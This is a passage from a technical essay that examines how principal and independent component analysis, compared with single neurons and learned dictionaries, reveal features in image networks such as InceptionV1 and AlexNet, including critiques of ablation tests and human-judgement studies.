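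Dey and colleagues drew each filter's frequency at random between 0.2 and 0.3 cycles per pixel, its angle between 0° and 90°, and its phase between −90° and 90°. They copied the number of filters, their 7 × 7 size and their two-pixel step from the Gabor-like filters in InceptionV1's first layer. The weights were the same for red, green and blue, so the filters don't detect hue.

They then collected activations, fitted each method with 3 and with 6 components, and looked for the three attributes in the optimised images. Independent component analysis recovered all three. Principal component analysis recovered frequency and phase but not angle. Non-negative matrix factorisation and locally linear embedding recovered none. The results were the same with 6 components as with 3.

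Principal component analysis found frequency and missed angle, which is surprising because angle has a much larger effect on these filters. A direct calculation from the weights shows that a filter with a frequency of 0.2 and a phase of 0 responds about half as strongly to otherwise matching stripes with a frequency of 0.3 as to stripes with its own frequency. It responds less than 1 per cent as strongly to stripes at right angles to its own.

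Phase may be the easiest attribute to find. If pixel values are measured from mid-grey and the filters have no bias terms, swapping light and dark in a patch reverses the sign of every weighted sum. For any component, the two ends of a row that runs through zero would therefore show a pattern and its negative, a phase change of 180°. A ReLU breaks this symmetry, and the 2020 paper probably used post-ReLU activations, but a bank with filters for both light-to-dark and dark-to-light edges could preserve some of it.

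The three attributes describe how the filters differ from one another, but photographs also vary in ways the attributes don't cover. Changes in contrast, for example, strengthen or weaken every filter's response at once. A component that follows contrast would describe the activations correctly but still count as a miss.

### The first two layers of InceptionV1

Dey and colleagues based their expectations for the real layers on a published study that sorted individual neurons into families. The first layer has Gabor filters, colour-contrast detectors and neurons that the study left uncategorised. The researchers therefore expected frequency, angle, phase and four colour contrasts. They expected the same seven attributes in the second layer, although it has more families, including detectors for hatching and for several colours at once. They fitted 16 components to each layer.

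| Expected attribute | First layer, principal components | First layer, ICA | Second layer, principal components | Second layer, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Angle | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Phase | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Green/purple contrast | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Orange/blue contrast | Found | Found | Found | Found |
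| Green/red contrast | Missed | Found | Missed | Found |
| Blue/red contrast | Found | Found | Found | Found |

ICA found all 14 expected attributes across the two layers, and principal component analysis found 11. In the first layer, principal component analysis found angle and missed frequency, which is the reverse of its result on the artificial bank.

A row of images can match a known feature but show only some of the cases the feature covers. For example, the row for the first independent component of the first layer shows vertical edges with increasing frequency. It counts as a match for frequency, but it doesn't show what happens to horizontal or diagonal edges as their frequency rises.

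The test also can't show whether the method found everything. Dey and colleagues made no predictions for the uncategorised neurons or for several of the families in the second layer. Finding an unexpected attribute could not change a method's result.

### Judging the matches by eye

Dey and colleagues judged every match themselves, knowing what they hoped to see. They published the rows they interpreted so that readers could disagree, but they don't report using judges who were unaware of the hypotheses or making a comparison with random directions.

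Random directions would be an important comparison because early layers respond mostly to stripes and colours, so almost any row from them will contain some. Suppose a random row has a 15 per cent chance of seeming to match a given attribute. At least one of 16 independent rows would then seem to match it 93 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for 3 rows, the number used in the smaller tests on the Gabor bank. A match among 16 components is therefore weaker evidence than a match among 3.

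The researchers also used their expected attributes to compare versions of the method during development. The InceptionV1 results therefore partly reflect that selection and are not an independent check of the finished method.

The results still support the modest claim that the rows contain recognisable changes in stripes and colours that other researchers had found with a different method. They are weaker evidence that ICA is better than principal component analysis, because that comparison depends on one missed attribute in the bank and three in the real layers, all judged by the same people.

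Instead of judging the Gabor bank's components by eye, an analyst could feed the bank synthetic stripes, vary one attribute at a time, and calculate how much each component's score changes. For real layers, Dey and colleagues suggest using Broden, a dataset with labelled visual concepts, to associate components with concepts quantitatively.

### Why a straight line can miss an angle

Even a perfect judge could miss an attribute if the row doesn't contain it. Consider four units that prefer stripes at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. For stripes at angle θ, each unit's response is

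1 + cos 2(θ − preferred angle)

The factor of 2 is there because stripes look the same after half a turn. The four units give these activation vectors:

| Angle of the stripes | Activation vector |
|---|---|
| 0° | (2, 1, 0, 1) |
| 45° | (1, 2, 1, 0) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 2, 1) |
| 135° | (1, 0, 1, 2) |

If all angles occur equally often, the mean activation is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the responses form a circle of radius √2 around it. The circle is equally wide in every direction in its plane, so two components share the variance equally and the other two have none.

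Suppose the fit happens to place the first component through the responses to 0° and 90°. Five evenly spaced targets along it are then (2, 1, 0, 1), (1.5, 1, 0.5, 1), (1, 1, 1, 1), (0.5, 1, 1.5, 1) and (0, 1, 2, 1). Stripes at a single angle can produce the first and the last, but none of the three in between. Stripes at 45° score zero on this component, but their activation vector is √2 away from the middle target, so the row of images never shows them.

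The two kinds of rendering fail in different ways here. An optimised image can combine patterns. If the responses to overlapping stripes add up, the second target is three quarters of the response to 0° plus one quarter of the response to 90°. The pictures would then show one set of stripes fading while a perpendicular set appears, with an even cross-hatch in the middle, rather than a single set turning.

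Real patches can't blend in this way unless the collection contains cross-hatching. The nearest patch shows stripes at 0° for every target on one side of the mean and at 90° for every target on the other, so the row jumps from one end of the component to the other. At the mean itself, all angles are equally close.

Most patches in a photograph contain no stripes. *Curve Detectors* reports that InceptionV1's curve neurons respond at only 10 per cent of positions. If the four units respond as rarely and output zero everywhere else, their mean activation falls to (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The first component, which explains 64 per cent of the variance, then measures whether a patch contains stripes, and angle moves to the second and third components.

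A row along the second component would now end at the target (1.1, 0.1, −0.9, 0.1). This target is 1.8 away from the response to stripes at 0°, but only 1.4 from the response to a blank patch. If the row showed the patch whose response is nearest to each target, every picture would be blank unless the collection also contained fainter stripes.

### What the circle leaves unexplained

Dey and colleagues instead attribute the missing angle to the requirement that principal components be perpendicular, which ICA doesn't share. The circle can't explain why ICA found the angle when principal component analysis did not, because that argument depends on the axes being straight, and ICA's axes are straight too. On an evenly filled circle, the scores also have the same distribution in every direction, so ICA has no basis for choosing one.

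A person may still identify the attribute. Someone who sees vertical stripes at one end of a row and horizontal stripes at the other may reasonably write down "angle", even if no diagonal stripes appear in between. This may be how principal component analysis was credited with finding angle in both InceptionV1 layers. Frequency, which the method missed in the first layer, isn't circular, since increasing frequency never leads back to the start.

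Unlike the example, the artificial bank has filters only for angles from 0° to 90°. The loop stays closed because the photographs still contain every angle. If we remove the unit that prefers 135°, the departures from the mean become (cos 2θ, sin 2θ, −cos 2θ). These points form an ellipse, with a variance of 1 along its length and 0.5 across it. The component that runs from 0° to 90° now comes first because it has the larger variance, rather than by chance, but it still skips the diagonal stripes.

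The circle therefore explains what is missing from a row that a person has named correctly, but not the failure on the Gabor bank.

### Perpendicular axes and features that are not perpendicular

Dey and colleagues' explanation works best when two attributes move the activations in similar directions. Suppose making the stripes finer moves a two-channel activation vector by (1, 0), and rotating them moves it by (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and the angle between them is 53°. Let the two attributes vary independently, each with variance 1. The covariance matrix then has 1.36 and 0.64 on its diagonal and 0.48 elsewhere.

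The first component is (2, 1)/√5, with a variance of 1.6, and the second is (1, −2)/√5, with a variance of 0.4. A step of length 1 along the first component makes the stripes 0.56 units finer and turns them by 0.56 units. The same step along the second makes them 1.12 units finer and turns them by 1.12 units in the opposite direction. Both attributes therefore change together in each component's row of images, although this layer represents each attribute along a straight line.

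Someone looking at the first row might notice only the finer stripes, label the row "frequency" and conclude that angle is missing. ICA can recover the two original directions, provided the attributes' strengths don't both follow a bell curve. This is a plausible but untested explanation of the result on the Gabor bank, because Dey and colleagues didn't measure the angles between the directions of their three attributes.

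We can also examine the explanation using the colour contrasts. Colour has three dimensions (red, green and blue), and removing overall brightness leaves two. If the four expected contrasts have the same arrangement within the patch, such as one colour on the left and the other on the right, they must share those two dimensions, so they can't all be perpendicular to each other.

With simple colour values, such as (1, 0, 0) for red and (1, 0, 1) for purple, the green/red axis is only 30° from the green/purple axis. In both layers, principal component analysis found green/purple but missed green/red, as expected if one component had to represent both axes. However, it also found both orange/blue and blue/red, which are only about 16° apart when orange is (1, 0.5, 0).

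This could be because components with similar colours can still be perpendicular if their spatial arrangements differ, or because a layer's filters can widen or narrow the angle between two contrasts. A simpler explanation is that a person judging by eye could easily call the same row either green/purple or green/red.

The colours may lie on a curve. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a survey by the interpretability company Goodfire, cites studies in which image models represent colours on smooth surfaces ordered by hue, saturation and lightness. A straight row from green to purple would then cut across the range of hues, as the row from 0° to 90° cuts across the circle of angles, and pass through grey in the middle.

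### Curved features in InceptionV1

There is now direct evidence of loops in InceptionV1, though it comes from curve detectors in a later layer than the two in the 2020 test. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found extra curve features in the gaps between neurons and also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. A sparse autoencoder split this neuron mainly into two single-curve features and one feature for both curves. With a stronger training penalty, the double feature weakened and the single ones grew. The number and form of the detectors depend partly on the autoencoder, as would be expected if they were slices of something continuous. The paper presents its results as examples, without a systematic test.

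In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) studied how such features change when the image rotates. She trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder to predict, from one image's activations, the activations for 16 rotations of the image and their mirror images. The curve features matched themselves again only after a 360° rotation, while a feature for straight lines did so after 180°.

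Fel, Jacobs and colleagues measured the shape of the loop in *Structuring Sparsity* (June 2026). They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder in which groups of directions switch on together. One group of 16 directions responded to curves at every orientation. The researchers rotated synthetic curves through a full circle, recorded what the group contributed to the activations, and split the resulting loop into harmonics. The nth harmonic repeats n times per turn, and a flat circle contains only the first.

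| Share of variance | 1st harmonic | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1's own response to the curves | 43.6% | 25.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% |
| The group's contribution | 58.9% | 18.3% | 12.0% | 7.2% |

As a control, the first harmonic of the input was kept and the rest was replaced with random noise of equal strength. The second and third harmonics then each accounted for only 0.04 per cent of the variance, so the higher harmonics are not an artefact of the measurement.

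The loop is therefore real, and it isn't flat. A similar loop appears in the four-unit example if we use many units and replace each response with max(0, cos 2(θ − preferred angle)), as a ReLU might. The first two components then hold 84 per cent of the variance, and the next two hold 15 per cent. Any two angles 90° apart have the same scores on the second pair. A row along one of these components might run from "0° or 90°" to "45° or 135°", which would be hard to name.

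The measurements don't establish Fel and colleagues' further conclusion that the curve neurons all read from a single continuous structure, because ten separate neurons can produce the same numbers. Any family of detectors with overlapping preferences spread around the circle traces a closed loop, and more selective detectors tend to produce stronger higher harmonics. The distinction matters little for making pictures, because a straight row is incomplete in either case.

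### Sampling beyond a single line

The most direct remedy is to sample a circle in the plane of two components v₁ and v₂:

target activation = μ + r(cos φ · v₁ + sin φ · v₂)

In the four-unit example, with r = √2, this formula gives the exact response to stripes at every angle. For instance, setting φ to 90° gives (1, 2, 1, 0), the response to stripes at 45°. The formula also removes the ambiguity between components with equal variance, because any pair in the same plane gives the same circle of pictures, though the circle may start at a different angle or run in the opposite direction.

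The analyst first has to find the right plane. Sixteen components form 120 pairs, and looking at one circle for each pair would take about four hours at the 2020 paper's estimate of about two minutes per row. Pairs with nearly equal variances are the obvious place to start, though such pairs also occur by chance. Plotting the two components' scores against each other helps, because a loop appears as a ring of dots and unrelated attributes usually do not.

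A flat circle is also only an approximation, because it lies in the plane of the first harmonic, which accounts for 43.6 per cent of the variance in InceptionV1's response to turning curves. Adding the other harmonics means following the response's actual path through activation space.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared a fitted curve with a straight line, mostly in language models. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The days of the week formed a loop. They then replaced the model's activation with 50 successive points between two of the averages and recorded its answers.

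The most likely answer passed through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, as the nearest patches do in the four-unit example. In some tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any expected answer near the middle of the line. *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds a similar advantage for curved paths on synthetic data, and it grows with the curvature. A straight row may therefore be good enough where an attribute bends only slightly.

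Wurgaft and colleagues could fit their curve because they knew the correct answer to every question. A method for discovering attributes has no such labels, but an analyst could use the plane only to sort the activations. The analyst would divide the ring into narrow sectors by φ, average the full activation vectors in each sector, and render the averages in order. Because each average includes all the channels, the path through the averages can bend out of the plane. This would work only if a single attribute determines the position around the ring, and it would blur any attribute that varies within a sector.

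Another option is to group related directions before fitting the components. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* notes that no single feature of a sparse autoencoder covers a whole curved structure, but several features together can reconstruct it. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues learn such groups during training. They then fit principal components to one group's contribution rather than to the whole activation vector, which removes most of the variation due to other attributes.

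They applied this to DINOv3, a vision transformer trained without labels. For each group, they sampled points along paths through the cloud of contributions, generated an image for each point, and placed real patches from the same regions beside the generated images. In one group, the images change smoothly from leafy cabbage to cauliflower florets. The groups used about three dimensions on average, even when up to 16 were available, so a single straight row of images would usually miss some of the variation.

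The evidence for this approach is promising but partial. On synthetic data with 128 known features, many of them circles, spheres and other curved shapes, a single group recovered 93 to 97 per cent of a feature's variance on average, compared with about 53 per cent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. But the researchers generated the data by adding up a few shapes at a time, which is what their method assumes. They also didn't test whether people could name the changes in the DINOv3 pictures.

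Naming what the pictures show may be harder when they don't form a single row. Fel and colleagues also fitted grids to the curved structures in SDXL, an image-generating model, and produced one image for each grid point. For prompts such as a hat or a cup of coffee, neighbouring images looked alike, but the grid's two axes had no clear meaning. A grid can cover more of what a layer represents than a straight row, but a person may need several words, or a map, to describe it.

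## Components compared with single neurons

In 2025, Dey and colleagues compared components with neurons in the same layer, instead of checking them against a list of expected attributes as they had before. They claimed that the most important components of AlexNet give more complete and more interpretable explanations than its most important neurons, a claim Dey had already made in his 2021 thesis.

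An explanation is complete if it accurately reflects what the network does, and interpretable if a person can understand it. An explanation can easily be one without the other. The full equation for AlexNet's first fully connected layer, fc1, is complete, but it is hard to understand because it contains about 38 million weights. A caption such as "detects dogs" is easy to understand but leaves out nearly everything the network does.

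For both components and neurons, "most important" means "highest variance". The claim covers only the highest-ranked of each. All the components together contain the same information as all the neurons, because one set of axes is a rotation of the other. The choice between components and neurons matters because nobody has time to look at every one.

### Explained variance

One measure of completeness is the share of a layer's variance that lies along the first k directions. Dey and colleagues calculated it for every layer of AlexNet, ranking both components and neurons from highest to lowest variance. In fc1, the first 42 components account for 80 per cent of the variance, while the same share takes 2,782 of the layer's 4,096 neurons.

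At the 2020 estimate of two minutes per row of pictures, 42 components take an hour and a half and 2,782 neurons take 93 hours.

Principal component analysis chooses the directions that capture the largest possible share of the variance, so the first k components capture at least as much as any k neurons in any layer of any network. The best k neurons capture the same share when the neurons' activations are uncorrelated. Because the method guarantees that neurons can't do better, only the size of the gap is a finding, and it reflects how much the neurons vary together.

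Weak correlations between the neurons of fc1 are enough to produce this gap, so the neurons need not be near-copies of one another. In a simplified fc1, all 4,096 neurons have the same variance, 42 components share 80 per cent of the total equally, and the other 4,054 components share the rest equally. The squared entries of a covariance matrix add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues, so the typical correlation between two of these neurons is only about 0.12. Two such neurons look almost unrelated on a plot, but thousands of them can still follow a few dozen shared patterns.

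The measure also understates how much variance a single neuron explains, because it counts only the neuron's own variance and ignores how well the neuron predicts the others. In the earlier two-channel example, each channel has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so by this measure the first channel explains half of the total variance of 10. But the first channel can also be used to predict the second. The best prediction of the second channel's departure from its mean is 4/5 of the first channel's departure, which leaves a variance of 5 − 16/5 = 1.8 unexplained. The first channel therefore accounts for 82 per cent of the total.

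In the simplified fc1, about 400 neurons would be enough to reconstruct 80 per cent of the variance in this way, although their own variances add up to only a tenth of the total. The components are still a shorter description, because 400 is about ten times as many as the 42 components needed. But the published ratio of 66 to 1 exaggerates how much a person would miss by studying neurons.

### Removing components and neurons

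Variance describes the activations but doesn't show how the network uses them. For the other measure of completeness, Dey and colleagues removed directions from a layer one after another and measured how often the network's top label was still correct on ImageNet's validation images. In most layers of AlexNet, removing the highest-variance components lowered accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons.

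To remove a component v from an activation vector a, a program can set its score to zero:

a − ((a − μ) · v) v

Setting a component's score to zero leaves the mean activation μ in place. Subtracting the whole projection, (a · v) v, can give a very different result. In the two-channel example, the mean is (4, 4), the first component points along (1, 1), and a patch produces (7, 6). Setting the score to zero gives (4.5, 3.5), an ordinary activation near the centre of the cloud. Subtracting the whole projection gives (0.5, −0.5), far from anything the layer normally outputs. Subtracting the whole projection would therefore make any component that points along the mean look important, even if its scores hardly varied.

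Ablating neurons also requires choosing a replacement value. The first neuron in this patch could become 0 or its mean, 4. After a ReLU, the mean may not be the less disruptive choice. If a neuron outputs 0 for most images, it rarely takes its mean value, and setting hundreds of such neurons to their small positive means could disrupt the network more than setting them to 0. An ablation curve therefore depends partly on the replacement value. Swapping scores between images would avoid this choice, because every replacement would be a score that really occurs.

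A larger difficulty is that removing the leading components takes away more variance than removing the same number of neurons. The first 42 components of fc1 hold 80 per cent of the variance, while 42 neurons of average variance hold about 1 per cent. A network that loses 80 per cent of the variance in a layer will almost certainly make more mistakes than one that loses 1 per cent, whatever the directions represent. The ablation result in most layers is thus close to what one would expect from the explained variance alone.

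Dey and colleagues also ran the removals in reverse, starting with the directions of lowest variance. The last k components hold less variance than any k neurons, so if removing components does less damage than removing neurons in this order, that is also what we would expect from the variances.

A fairer test would match the variance removed, for example by comparing the loss from removing 42 components of fc1 with the loss from removing 2,782 neurons. Removing the components would probably still do more damage, because it deletes the shared patterns from every neuron at once. Removing 2,782 neurons leaves 1,314 that still follow those patterns, so the next layer receives them at perhaps a third of their usual strength.

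AlexNet was also trained with dropout, which switches off a random half of fc1's outputs at each training step, so later layers learn not to depend on any single neuron in fc1. Networks trained without dropout may tolerate the loss of neurons less well, so the gap between the curves could be smaller for them.

The most informative layers may be the exceptions to the pattern, where removing k neurons does at least as much damage as removing the first k components. Those components always hold at least as much variance as any k neurons, so the network must depend on the neurons in these layers for something that their variance does not reflect.

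### Why a weak component can matter more than a strong one

The weights of the next layer help to explain how that can happen. Let W be the matrix of those weights, and leave aside the ReLU in between. Removing a score s along the component v changes the next layer's weighted sums by −s · Wv. On average over the images, the squared size of this change is

λ ‖Wv‖²

where λ is the component's variance. Principal component analysis looks only at λ. If one component has a variance of 9 and the next layer shrinks it to a tenth of its length, the result is 0.09. If another has a variance of 0.1 and the next layer triples it, the result is 0.9. The second component has ten times the effect, and it could easily be too far down the list for anyone to look at it.

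Two experiments on other networks suggest that variance is still a useful guide. *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* trains simple classifiers on the leading components of each block of a residual network. In the later half of the network, these classifiers need only one to ten components to match the network's own accuracy. In those blocks, components that account for only 20 to 40 per cent of the variance are enough to reach 90 per cent of the best accuracy.

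This supports looking at the leading components first, but it also undermines explained variance as a measure of completeness. If 40 per cent of the variance is enough to classify nearly as well as possible, most of the other 60 per cent has little to do with the labels, and a target such as 80 per cent is arbitrary.

In the earlier blocks, a classifier that compares each image with its nearest neighbours improves up to about 100 components and then gets much worse, probably because the weak components add noise to the distances. A support vector machine, which learns how much weight to give each component, keeps improving as more are added. So the weak components in early layers do contain information about the labels, but a classifier has to weight them properly to use it.

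*Principal Component Networks* builds smaller networks around the high-variance directions of larger ones. For ResNet and VGG image classifiers, the smaller networks train faster and reach comparable accuracy. One built from a wide 20-layer ResNet is 0.58 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary 110-layer ResNet.

However, neither experiment shows which directions the original network uses. In the first, new classifiers take the components as input and may use information that the original network's later layers ignore. In the second, the smaller network is trained after the change, so it can learn to do without whatever is missing. Ablation is a more direct test because it leaves all the weights unchanged.

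Ablation can also miss directions that matter for only one class, if its effect is measured by overall accuracy. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, so removing such a direction can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if the network then gets every image of that class wrong. Variance and average accuracy both give more weight to common features, so agreement between them is weak evidence about rare ones. Detecting the damage to a particular class requires measuring accuracy on that class separately.

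### Telling an ordered row from a shuffled one

To test interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 participants two rows of pictures for the same component or neuron. One row was in the correct order and the other was a random shuffle of the same pictures. Participants had to pick the row that changed coherently from left to right, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

Components did better than neurons on average in each layer of AlexNet. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer (conv2) and the first two fully connected layers (fc1 and fc2). The paper's abstract calls the components "significantly more interpretable".

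This is a clear improvement on the 2020 test, in which the researchers judged their own pictures, because each answer is right or wrong and participants don't need to know what the researchers expected. With 22 participants, though, the result holds for averages over many rows and not for a particular component. If all 22 guessed on the same row, 16 or more would still choose correctly about 3 per cent of the time.

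The task is based on the idea that someone who can't tell the ordered row from the shuffled one hasn't understood what changes along it. That is usually true, but people can also pick the ordered row without understanding what changes. Suppose a row has five patches with horizontal stripes followed by five with vertical stripes. The pattern changes once in this row and about five times in a typical shuffle, so nearly everyone would pick the ordered row. Yet nothing changes gradually, and a viewer who wrote down "the angle of the stripes increases" would be wrong about every angle in between. A row that goes from dark to light would also be easy to pick, even if the component mainly measured something else that tends to occur in bright photographs.

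Participants may fail the task on some neurons that have a clear meaning. Suppose a neuron responds only to fur, and only the last of ten pictures contains any. The other nine have no visible order, so the position of the fur is the participant's only clue. Someone shown the neuron's ten strongest patches would recognise fur at once. The task suits directions that vary steadily from end to end, as components often do, better than neurons that rarely activate.

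### How the display affects the comparison

The method of choosing pictures probably widens the gap further. For both neurons and components, the 2025 version finds the real patches nearest to each point on a line. In the simplified fc1, each neuron accounts for 1/4,096 of the variance, so its standard deviation is 1/64 of the typical distance between an activation and the mean. The highest value to expect in a million images is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. For a neuron, a target at that value lies at only 8 per cent of the typical distance, compared with 68 per cent for one of the 42 leading components.

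A rough calculation with normally distributed scores puts the nearest of a million photographs about 3 standard deviations from average for the component, but only about 0.1 above average for the neuron. The neuron's row would therefore consist of similar, unremarkable photographs that nobody could put in order, even if its strongest examples were clear.

Real neurons in fc1 differ in variance, and those with the highest variance would do better than the calculation suggests. It still gives a plausible reason for the large differences in fc1 and fc2, which have 4,096 neurons each. It doesn't explain the difference in conv2, which has at most a few hundred neurons. Its neurons may really be harder to read, or several of them may share attributes, such as colour and angle, that a component combines.

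The user study is therefore good evidence that rows for high-variance components are easier to put in order than rows for neurons when both are illustrated with nearest patches. It is much weaker evidence that the neurons themselves are hard to understand. Adding rows of the patches that activate each neuron most strongly, or rows for random directions, would help to separate these two claims.

### Confirmation bias

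An analyst using the method also has to write down what changes along a row, rather than pick out the ordered row. Dey and colleagues warned in 2020 that confirmation bias can affect this step. Someone who expects a component to represent the fineness of stripes will look at their fineness, and may not notice if the stripes also turn by 30 degrees along the row.

The shuffling task doesn't address this problem. A participant can choose the correct row because the stripes turn, while an analyst labels the same row "frequency". The participant's choice is correct, but the label is still wrong or incomplete. The risk of mislabelling is probably greater in deeper layers, where more things in a patch might be changing and earlier studies offer less guidance about what to expect.

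The labels would be fairly easy to test. One person writes a description after seeing half of the patches for a component. A second person, who has seen only the description, looks at pairs of new patches and says which has the higher score. If the description is useless, the second person will be right about half the time. The same test can compare rival descriptions. "Dog faces" and "round dark spots" may both fit a row of patches, but they imply different scores for a photograph of a plate of olives.

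If most dog faces in the collection also contain round dark spots, random pairs will rarely separate the two descriptions, and both will score well. It would be more useful to choose pairs on which the descriptions disagree.

### A larger study with learned dictionaries

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence from human participants that neurons are not the best units to look at, but it compared them with the elements of learned dictionaries rather than with principal components. Learned dictionaries are sets of directions fitted to a layer's activations. The study collected 16,835 responses from 481 participants in three online experiments, two using ResNet50 and one using VGG16.

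For the dictionaries they used CRAFT, which relies on non-negative matrix factorisation, so the study doesn't test principal components.

Each participant saw only neurons or only dictionary elements. In every trial, nine images on the right strongly activated the neuron or element, and nine on the left served as a contrast. The participant had to decide which of two new images in the middle shared the pattern on the right. Nine practice trials preceded the 40 main trials, each of which used a different neuron or element.

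Colin and colleagues took 80 neurons from each network, across 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 layers of VGG16. For each neuron, they drew the nine strong examples at random from the 150 validation images that activated it most. In the basic version of the task, the contrasting images came from the 20 that activated it least. They also required each direction to matter for the network's decisions, which they checked by measuring how sensitive the output was to that direction.

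The basic version has a weakness that they call a semantic confound. For instance, if the nine strong examples all show birds and only one of the two new images does, a participant can answer correctly without noticing the pattern that activates the neuron, so they added a control for this.

Across the experiments, people recognised the pattern more reliably for dictionary elements than for neurons, and the advantage grew with depth. The large differences that Dey and colleagues found in fc1 and fc2 fit this trend, but the large difference they found in conv2, an early layer, does not.

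This study answers one of the objections to the smaller one, because neurons still do worse when they are represented by their strongest examples, which show them at their best. Components might not do equally well in the same task, because the strongest examples illustrate only one end of a component, and a component that mixes two attributes could produce nine images with little in common.

The success of non-negative matrix factorisation is also striking because the method recovered none of the expected attributes in the 2020 tests on synthetic filters. The two results are compatible because a part found by this method can make a good detector, with strong examples that all look alike, and still make a row that shows little, since the points on it differ only in strength. How well a set of directions performs depends on what people are shown and what task they are given.

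Colin and colleagues also measured how widely each dictionary element spreads over the neurons. For an element d in a layer of p neurons, they calculate

(√p − ‖d‖₁ / ‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the entries and ‖d‖₂ is the element's length. With four neurons, an element (1, 0, 0, 0) that coincides with a single neuron gives 1, an even mixture (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 0, and (3, 1, 0, 0) gives 0.74.

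The dictionary elements were more spread out across neurons in ResNet50 than in VGG16. This hid a difference between the networks when people judged single neurons, but when they judged the elements, they found ResNet50 more interpretable. How much a person misses by studying neurons therefore varies between networks, and AlexNet's results may not apply to others.

### The rotation experiment

An older result seems to suggest that single neurons are not such a poor choice of axes. The Network Dissection experiment counted a unit as a concept detector if the areas where it was highly active overlapped enough with areas that people had labelled with a concept, such as "dog" or "grass". A complete random rotation of the axes left AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer with 80 per cent fewer unique concept detectors than the original neurons gave.

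Neurons can be better than random directions and still be worse than directions fitted to the data. Network Dissection and the shuffling task also measure different things. Network Dissection tests whether the highest activations on every axis match a labelled concept. A component that runs smoothly from fine to coarse texture could do very well in the shuffling task and still match no label.

In the simplified fc1, explaining 80 per cent of the variance takes 2,782 neurons, and would take around 3,000 directions from a random set of perpendicular axes, so neurons are hardly better than random axes by this measure. If the same is true of the fifth convolutional layer, explained variance would not reflect the advantage in readability that Network Dissection found for neurons there. One set of directions can be far more readable than another while explaining no more of the variance, so the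 gap between 42 components and 2,782 neurons doesn't by itself show that components are easier to read.

Existing methods could settle the matter. An analyst could count concept detectors among the components of the same layer and add random directions to the shuffling task. If components did better than neurons in the shuffling task but more of the neurons were concept detectors, the choice between them would depend on whether the goal is to describe gradual changes or to find detectors.

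### Components as a baseline

Dey and colleagues recommend avoiding neurons for networks like AlexNet and using "a basis, such as principal components" that takes account of how neurons work together. They do not argue that principal components are the best possible directions, and they accept that the analysis gives only a linear view of curved structure and is far from ideal. On this reading, principal component analysis is a simple baseline that uses no labels and has almost no settings. If it can improve on neurons, habit is not a good enough reason to explain a layer neuron by neuron.

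That argument holds despite most of the objections above, because it requires only a modest advantage. They suggest sparse autoencoders as a way to find better directions. Colin and colleagues decided against using these in their study because sparse autoencoders are sensitive to their training settings and can learn directions with negative entries, which no activation can match after a ReLU. Principal components fitted after a ReLU can also have negative entries, but they are not sensitive to training settings.
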